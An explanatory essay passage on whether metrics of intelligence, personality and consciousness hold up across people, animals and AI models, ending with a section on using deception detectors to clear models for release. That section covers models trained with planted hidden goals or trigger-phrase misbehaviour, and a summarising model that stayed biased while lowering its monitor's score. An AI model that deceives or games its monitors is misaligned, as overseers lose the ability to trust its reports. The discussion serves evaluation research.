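The other measures cover how closely sensing and action depend on each other, whether internal states help predict what the system does next, how often it develops new ways of acting, whether it keeps producing novelty, and how efficiently it learns while staying alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect a conventional machine to do well on skill but badly on semantic closure, and a living cell to do well on semantic closure. They present the measures as a preliminary plan for experiments.

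The measure of learning also requires weights. It divides the improvement in skill by the total resources used (data, energy, development and time). These have different units, so researchers must choose a reference value and a weight for each. López-Díaz and Gershenson want researchers to fix these choices in advance and report the four amounts separately, which would at least let readers try other weights.

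Profiles are better than single scores when aspects don't vary together, but they don't solve the problem of comparing substrates. Each dimension is a proposed metric and needs evidence that it means the same thing in an octopus as in a robot. *Cognition spaces* places cells, lab-grown tissues and animals on three axes of complexity, but notes that their positions are only relative and that "the space is not metric", so each axis is ordinal at best.

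### The case for one number

A single number summarizes people's performance across mental tests better than one might expect. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains this.

Researchers often describe the strength of such a pattern by the share of the variation in scores that the best single weighted sum of the tests can account for. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r, the share for k tests is:

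share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

The largest factor explains only 8% of the variance in scores on 12 unrelated tests. Its share rises to 54% if the correlations between the tests are all 0.5, and to 81% if they are all 0.79. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for human tests. The general factor also helps predict people's education, job performance and health, which is good evidence that it is more than a feature of the tests.

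Language models often have an even stronger general factor. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79% for 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort). The last two analyses used scores from the same testing firm, so they are not fully independent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% on a different set of benchmarks.

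Such results make a combined index reasonable for many purposes. Zhu reports that Ho and colleagues put 179 models on one capability scale in 2025 by linking 38 benchmarks. Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out by predicting models' scores on each of four benchmarks, meant to represent paid professional work, from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement held for two linear prediction methods but reversed for two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. Someone choosing between these models would lose fairly little by using the average.

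Researchers disagree more about how many factors there are. A common method keeps only the factors stronger than those in random data of the same size. It gave one factor in Zhu's data and up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. The same method gave five in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), or six after adjusting for model size. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon and colleagues, 2025) applied a different rule to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight. A dominant first factor is therefore compatible with several smaller ones, and the count depends on the benchmarks, the models and the rule.

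### When the population changes

Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among adults of the same age, the correlation should mostly disappear because age no longer varies.

Release date plays a similar role among language models, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. A similar adjustment by Krakauer to the five-benchmark data lowered the share from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore seems to explain part of the general factor, but a large part remains.

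Krakauer also compared models from different periods. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. Still, it would make sense for the correlations to weaken as developers trained some models specifically for long chains of reasoning.

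Correlations could change much more between substrates. People who are good at arithmetic also tend to have large vocabularies, so an arithmetic test is a rough guide to a person's general ability. A pocket calculator would get full marks on the test but has no vocabulary. It lacks whatever links the two skills in people, such as schooling or general health.

Putting people and machines into one analysis doesn't solve this either. Suppose 100 people average 0 and 100 models average 10 on each of two tests. Within each group, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across all 200 is 0.96, only because one group is better at both tests. Someone who saw only the combined result might infer a general ability that explains none of the differences between one person and another, or between one model and another.

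It is therefore a warning sign if the argument for a single score rests on correlations from one kind of system, or on a difference between two kinds.

### Equal scores and equal amounts

Even if a property has one dimension in two populations, scores may relate to it differently in each, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do to temperature. Measurement invariance rules this out by requiring equal amounts of the property to produce the same distribution of scores in every population. The psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote in 1935 that the abilities defining a test in one population should be the same as those defining it in another. The statistician Harold Hotelling wrote "Is this possible?" in the margin, according to Sterner's thesis on measurement invariance, which quotes both.

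Psychologists usually test for invariance with a model of this form for each question or task:

score = intercept + loading × ability + random error

The loading is how much the score rises when ability rises by one unit, and the intercept sets the starting level. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which concerns survey questions about people's values, distinguishes three levels of invariance:

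- Configural invariance: the same items measure the same factors in each population.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so a one-unit increase in the property has the same meaning in each population.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can compare average levels.

The full definition also requires the random error to follow the same distribution in each group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that scale scores can't be compared between groups if even configural invariance fails.

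Suppose a score equals 2 + ability in one population and 5 + half of ability in another, with no random error.

| Ability | Score in the first population | Score in the second population |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 |

A score of 10 means an ability of 8 in the first population and 10 in the second. The scores rank members perfectly within each population but can put members of different populations in the wrong order. Someone in the first population with an ability of 8 scores 10, while someone in the second with an ability of 9 scores 9.5. Below an ability of 6, the error favours the second population instead.

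If the loadings were equal and only the intercepts differed, so that the score was 2 + ability in one population and 5 + ability in the other, a gain of three points would mean the same in both. But a score of 10 would mean an ability of 8 in the first and 5 in the second.

### Why one formula can't show invariance

Researchers see the scores but not the abilities. Suppose both populations in the table have an average ability of 8, so their average scores are 10 and 9. A researcher who applied the first formula to both would conclude that the second population had an average ability of 7, and could not detect the mistake from the scores alone.

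Now suppose everyone takes two more tests, and both new scores equal 2 + ability in each population. The first population averages 10, 10 and 10 on the three tests, while the second averages 9, 10 and 10. A real difference in ability would have changed all three averages, so this pattern suggests a problem with the first test. The spread of scores in the second population also suggests this, because scores on the first test are only half as spread out as those on the other two.

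This method finds indicators that behave differently from the rest. If all three tests had changed in the same way, the result would have looked like a real difference in ability. Researchers therefore need an independent reason to trust at least a few of their indicators.

K, phi and Legg and Hutter's formula each produce one number from one formula. However much data someone collects, those numbers alone can't show measurement invariance. The measures might still have it, but showing that would require other indicators of the same property. Using several versions of a formula doesn't easily solve the problem. For example, six measures of integrated information disagreed on simple networks.

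Measurement invariance often fails even between groups of people. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that psychologists rarely test for it and often find violations when they do. This should lower expectations for a score meant to cover both people and machines.

### Personality tests given to language models

Personality questionnaires allow a direct check because they have many items and researchers already know how people answer them. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 language models a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people.

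Each trait has items worded in opposite directions. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues use this to separate the trait from the response bias:

trait = midpoint + (forward average − reverse average) ÷ 2

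bias = (forward average + reverse average) ÷ 2 − midpoint

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. A person who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only forward items would make that model look neurotic, and one with only reverse items would make it look calm.

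Forward and reverse averages should correlate negatively if people or models differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. The models' correlations stayed positive without the five models that gave the same answer to every item.

Meyer and colleagues estimated that bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. These percentages depend on how much the trait varies, so they would also be high if all the models had similar personalities. Either way, ranking the models by their questionnaire scores would mostly rank them by bias. The ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, had less bias than the others but more than the average person.

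The problem affects choice tasks as well as self-descriptions. The researchers used some of these tasks to measure willingness to take risks. If the risky option is always labelled B, a model that prefers the letter B will appear willing to take risks. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the apparent consistency of the models' answers depended almost entirely on how many items were written so that the trait and the bias would lead to different answers.

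According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to three language models in 2023. The items didn't form the five groups they form in people, and the five-factor model fitted badly even where a standard measure of consistency was good. Wang and colleagues also failed to recover the Big Five from models' answers in 2025. Greater capability may not solve every such problem, since Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models shifted their answers further towards what sounds socially desirable.

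*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports results for 50 models and 45 questionnaires designed for people. The models differed mainly along one dimension, even though the questionnaires covered many subjects. That dimension was associated with items about inner life and with how socially desirable an answer was. It might therefore reflect how readily a model describes itself as having feelings, or how strongly its training pushed it towards attractive answers, and the dimension's strength doesn't settle which property it measures.

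Together, these studies make a strong case against interpreting a model's score on a human personality questionnaire as if it were a person's. Items that mostly reflect a trait in people mostly reflect something else in these models. This is a deeper problem than a difference in intercepts, which researchers might have corrected by adding or subtracting a few points.

### A better shared test

People and language models may still have measurable traits in common despite these failures. The fault may lie in the test, just as a water thermometer spaces temperatures badly because of a fault in the thermometer. *Position* (2025) similarly says that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have one at all. It recommends developing tests specifically for AI systems, as do Meyer and colleagues, who call for items that separate traits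 from biases.

Such tests could be useful for comparing models, though writing new questions won't be enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire designed for language models and still found a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

A test that suits only AI systems also can't place them on a scale with people. That would require some items that work the same way in both populations. Tasks are probably more promising than self-report questions, because an observer can check what the person or model does. For example, both could choose between a safe and a risky bet, with the labels and order varied so that a preference for one label cancels out. Researchers could then drop tasks that work differently in the two groups, but they would need to check the remaining ones on new people and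 new models, because a match reached by dropping tasks might only be luck.

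## What evidence would validate a metric across substrates

A cross-substrate metric should pass several checks, including a check of the shared test on new people and new models. The table lists seven, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so that researchers can reject a weak metric before paying for a large experiment.

| Test | The metric fails if |
|---|---|
| Fix every free choice in advance | Another reasonable choice reverses its rankings, and no evidence shows which choice is right |
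| State the verdicts on clear cases before calculating them | It gets a clear case wrong |
| Compare it with simpler measures | Something like size or age does just as well on the same data |
| Change only the property | The score stays the same |
| Change everything except the property | The score moves |
| Compare it with independent methods | They agree no better than measures of different properties do |
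| Predict results in a substrate not used to build it | The predictions are wrong, or no result could have counted against them |

Temperature passes all seven for everyday objects, so the list isn't impossibly strict.

Researchers should write down the graining, baseline, threshold and statistical method before seeing any scores. This stops them from picking the version that gives the answer they expected, but it doesn't show that they chose well. They should also calculate the metric under other reasonable choices. K would fail this check as a way of ranking flatworms against amoebas, because its value for the same flatworm ranged from 0.1 to 44 depending on how many genes the flatworm was assumed to have to change.

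ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and replied from fixed scripts, is a clear negative case for testing a consciousness metric. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates how likely a system is to be conscious from the viewpoint of several theories. Each estimate started at a probability of 1/6, and every viewpoint lowered it for ELIZA, to 0.03 at most. The check is useful because ELIZA sounds slightly human, so a method that gave too much weight to conversation would have scored it higher. But passing is only a minimum requirement, since the people who choose such a model's inputs already know what the answer should be.

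Changing the property alone is difficult. Falling asleep changes a person's consciousness, but also their breathing, muscle tone and responsiveness. Researchers can separate consciousness from some of these by studying cases where one is present without the other. Under ketamine, people are unresponsive but often conscious, and PCI stays above the cut-off. If PCI had fallen below it, that would have suggested that PCI measures responsiveness.

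The changes that should leave a score unaffected depend on what the metric is meant to measure. Moving a program to a different type of computer shouldn't affect a score for intelligence if the program behaves the same. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would expect phi, its measure of consciousness, to change, because they think the hardware matters. Either position is reasonable if people state it before the test, since otherwise they could explain any result afterwards.

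### Campbell and Fiske's table

Two measures can agree because they measure the same property or because they work in the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlate the results. Agreement between different methods for the same property is convergent evidence. If measures of different properties agree less, that is discriminant evidence.

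One of their examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits.

| | Courtesy, ratings | Honesty, ratings | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, ratings | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, ratings | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
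| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself.

Courtesy and honesty were each measured by classmates' ratings and by a word test. The two measures of courtesy correlate at only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty at 0.12, but ratings of courtesy correlate at 0.74 with ratings of honesty. Courtesy on the word test even correlates slightly better with rated honesty (0.14) than with rated courtesy. Children may have given classmates they liked high ratings on everything. The 0.74 probably reflects how children rate each other more than how courtesy relates to honesty, but someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are nearly always honest.

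Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree clearly better than chance, better than measures that share neither trait nor method, and better than measures of different traits that share a method. The fourth requirement is that the traits should be related to each other in a similar way whichever methods researchers use. Very few of the studies Campbell and Fiske examined came close to meeting all four. A 1937 study of animals had the same problem as studies of people's opinions of each other. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, but hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box.

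To test a cross-substrate metric, researchers could measure consciousness and intelligence in two unrelated ways each and put the correlations between the measures in a table. If a measure of consciousness based on brain recordings correlated more strongly with a measure of intelligence from the same recordings than with the other measure of consciousness, it would probably be picking up something about the recordings. Researchers would need a separate table for each kind of system, because large differences between people and machines can create a correlation by themselves.

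### Whether AI benchmarks pass

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. It left out eight benchmarks that separated the models poorly or gave unreliable rankings, and grouped the rest by what they were supposed to measure.

Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models similarly. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so there was little evidence that the two groups measured different things. By contrast, safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations with each other near or below zero.

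The bias benchmarks showed a pattern similar to the schoolchildren's ratings. A model's gender bias score on one benchmark predicted its racial bias score on the same benchmark better than its gender bias score on a different one. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, a shared subject no longer predicted closer agreement.

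They also examined BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that it can't tell from the passage. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for a new model, so a company could announce that its model had become less biased when it had only become better at reasoning.

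Some of the weak correlations may be due to the concepts rather than the tests. "Bias" could cover several unrelated tendencies, and Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as proof that a benchmark is badly made. The method can also support a benchmark's validity. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests were clearly distinct from those for wrongly refusing harmless ones, as their designers intended, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

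Few benchmark designers collect this type of evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six major conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

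These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The papers also date from 2018 to 2024, and practice may have improved since. Even so, language models are all built in broadly similar ways, and researchers can easily run thousands of tests on them. If designers often skip these checks for language models, readers shouldn't assume that a metric that also covers cells and brains is valid.

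### Moving outwards from humans

The philosopher Tim Bayne has described the ideal test for consciousness as "something like a thermometer that you could point at any substance" (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *Can We Measure Consciousness*). Such a universal test may be unattainable, according to *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024), which discusses three ways to validate more limited tests.

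A researcher can argue that a new test is a version of one that people already accept. For example, doctors treat following commands as a sign of consciousness. Some patients who can't move will imagine playing tennis when asked, and a brain scan can detect this, so it seems fair to count it as following a command. But this argument can't justify using the new test on a population where the original test doesn't work. Language models routinely follow commands, and few people would accept that as proof of consciousness.

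Researchers could instead derive a test from a theory. But Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories of consciousness that researchers take seriously, most of them developed for adult humans. This approach is also circular, because theories and measures each depend on the other.

One proposal is to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category like copper that exists in nature whether or not people find it useful. Researchers would start with several rough tests in adults who can report their experiences and keep those that agree. They would then apply these tests to neighbouring groups, such as sedated people, patients with brain injuries and infants. Where the tests disagreed, researchers would revise their confidence in each one, including its use in healthy adults. They would move on to more distant cases, such as AI systems, only later. Scientists improved on the sense of touch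 with thermometers in a similar way.

The method assumes that a natural kind exists, which *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* treats as something to discover. A search for whatever explains our successful predictions about conscious people might turn up only the mechanism that makes information available throughout the brain. The paper argues that this result would be strong evidence that experience always accompanies that mechanism.

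It is also unclear which populations count as neighbours. Bayne and colleagues point out that a newborn is closer than an octopus to a human adult by some standards, such as ancestry, but further away by others, such as mental abilities. The order in which populations are tested matters because confidence gained in one carries over to the next.

The main objection is that each step away from humans weakens the inference. Suppose an indicator has a 90% chance of keeping its relation to consciousness at each of five steps. The chance that it survives all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and nobody knows whether the real chance at each step is as high as 90%.

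Koch suggests that bridging cases between brains and machines could limit the loss. Researchers have already connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game, and others are designing chips that work more like neurons. With enough such systems, experimenters could separately change the material, how the parts affect each other, and the timing of the activity. If indicators that agree in brains stopped agreeing when only the material changed, that would count against using them on machines.

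Adding intermediate cases helps only if researchers can notice when an indicator goes wrong. Otherwise, it just divides the same distance into more steps. With consciousness, they could notice only that indicators had started to disagree. But several indicators might all respond to complex activity, and so go on agreeing in a system that had complex activity but no experiences. Koch accepts that continued agreement would meet a necessary condition without showing that the indicators still track consciousness. Intermediate cases are therefore much better at exposing bad indicators than at confirming good ones.

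*From cacophony to hierarchy* makes these assumptions explicit instead of trying to remove them. It sorts theories into five levels, according to what consciousness would depend on if they were true: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the workings of a living organism, or an organism's interaction with its environment. The user decides how much confidence to place in each level and how well a system meets that level's indicators. The model then calculates a weighted average.

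The choice of weights can change the result a lot. Suppose there were only two levels, and a machine's probability of being conscious was 0.8 if computation is what matters and 0.01 if being a living organism is what matters. From the same evidence, someone who gave 90% of the weight to computation would arrive at 0.72, while someone who gave 90% to being a living organism would arrive at 0.09.

The full model gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. For current language models, its results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how confident the user is in each level and how they read the evidence. The paper warns that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and isn't an estimate of the real uncertainty. The framework is a good way to find out why two people disagree about a machine, but it can't show which of them is right without labelled machines to check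 it against.

### An experiment designed by rivals

A good example of stating predictions in advance is the joint experiment that later set off the quarrel over whether IIT is scientific. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed on what would count as a pass or failure for each theory, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

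*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results from 256 participants. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 of them and with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All the participants viewed clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and looked out for a few targets.

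Both theories had some success. Researchers could tell from activity at the back of the brain and in the prefrontal cortex whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Some areas at the back of the brain also stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as IIT predicted.

But each theory also failed an important test:

- IIT predicted that areas responding to faces or objects would stay synchronised with early visual areas for as long as the picture lasted. The synchrony was brief. This result is somewhat uncertain because few electrodes were in early visual areas.
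- Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. The same analysis found this pattern elsewhere in the brain, so it could have detected it.

The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which particular face or object a person saw, although the person was clearly aware of it.

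None of this tested phi. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested where and when each theory expects the relevant brain activity. If a prediction failed, a theorist could change the expected location and keep the formula. For the same reason, a complete success for IIT wouldn't have shown that phi measures consciousness.

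The experiment also had limited power to choose between theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) argues that the experiment tested types of prediction more than individual theories, because other theories make some of the same predictions. That criticism is fair, but learning that several theories share a mistake is much better than having each side run its own favourable experiments. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to extend tests of the same two theories from humans to monkeys and mice.

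Supporters of rival metrics could use the same procedure by finding systems that their metrics score differently and agreeing on an observation that would settle which metric was right. This seems possible for intelligence or deception, but for consciousness in a computer, nobody has yet proposed an observation that both sides would accept.

### Clearing an AI system for release

Suppose a developer wants to use a deception score to decide whether a model is safe to release. The detector's sensitivity, the share of deceptive cases it flags, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of honest cases it clears, is also 95%. If one case in 1,000 is deceptive, the results for 100,000 cases would be:

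| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. If a second detector had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 27% of the cases both flagged would be deceptive. With a third such detector, 87% of the cases all three flagged would be deceptive. But if all three relied on the same shortcut, the extra alarms would add almost nothing. This is why Campbell and Fiske stressed independent methods.

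For a release decision, missed cases matter more than false alarms. In the table, only about one cleared case in 19,000 is deceptive, but that figure assumes that deception is rare and that the detector works as well as it did in testing. If the cases are instead whole models, one in five is deceptive, and the detector catches only half of those because their deception differs from the test examples, about 12% of the models it clears would be deceptive. Such a drop in accuracy is realistic, since some existing detectors did little better than guessing when they were moved from prompted lies to trained ones.

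Researchers can measure a metric's errors by testing it on models with planted properties. One team trains a hidden goal or habit into some models and gives others the same amount of harmless training. A second team then tries to tell them apart using the metric. The planted property is nearly the only difference between the two groups. A metric that can't detect planted deception has failed, and one that also flags the harmlessly trained models may be detecting the extra training.

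A detector's success at finding planted behaviour is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be only a reflex. Smith and colleagues note that later work suggested this was the case for models trained to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appeared. A detector that finds the reflex might miss a plan that a model developed during ordinary training. These tests would be more convincing if different teams planted different properties by different methods, and if the detector's designers saw none of the models beforehand.

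The score may also stop working once developers use it to choose or train models. Suppose they have 1,000 versions of a model, of which 100 are deceptive, and discard every version the detector flags. With the same 95% accuracy, 860 versions remain and only five are deceptive, which is a large improvement. But if the detector makes the same mistakes each time, running it again would miss the same five. If deception helps with the task and the developers then pick the best performer, they could well pick one of them.

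Training can do the same thing gradually, because a model can lower its score by behaving better or by becoming harder to detect. The model that summarised loan applications avoided mentioning nationality but stayed biased, so anyone relying on its monitor's score would have thought the problem was solved.

Using a detector in training might still reduce deception overall, and Smith and colleagues list this among its possible uses. But developers can't then rely on the same detector to show that training worked. They would need a separate one, preferably one that works differently, that had played no part in training or in choosing between versions of the model. The second detector also becomes less reliable as evidence if they keep adjusting the model until it stops flagging deception.

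### How much evidence each use needs

A metric can be useful before it passes every test. To serve as a research clue, it needs a clear definition, choices fixed in advance and some sign that it does more than a simpler measure. If K leads a biologist to study how flatworms find the right genes, the work may be worthwhile even if K has nothing to do with intelligence. A mistake in this kind of use mostly wastes the researcher's time.

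Before a metric is used as a warning that prompts closer study, there should be evidence from the kind of system in question that flagged systems have the property more often than that kind of system does in general. Most alarms can still be false. The example above has about 53 false alarms for every real one, which would be acceptable if each alarm took a minute to check and a missed case could do serious harm, but not if each took months to investigate. Developers shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as reassurance unless they know how often the metric misses real cases.

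A decision based on the score alone needs far more evidence. The metric should have passed all seven tests, including on models trained in the same way as the one being considered for release, and its error rates should be known for the type of deception relevant to the decision. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1% of deceptive models, researchers would have to test it on about 300 independent examples of such models without a miss. Cooney and colleagues trained only 13 models to lie.
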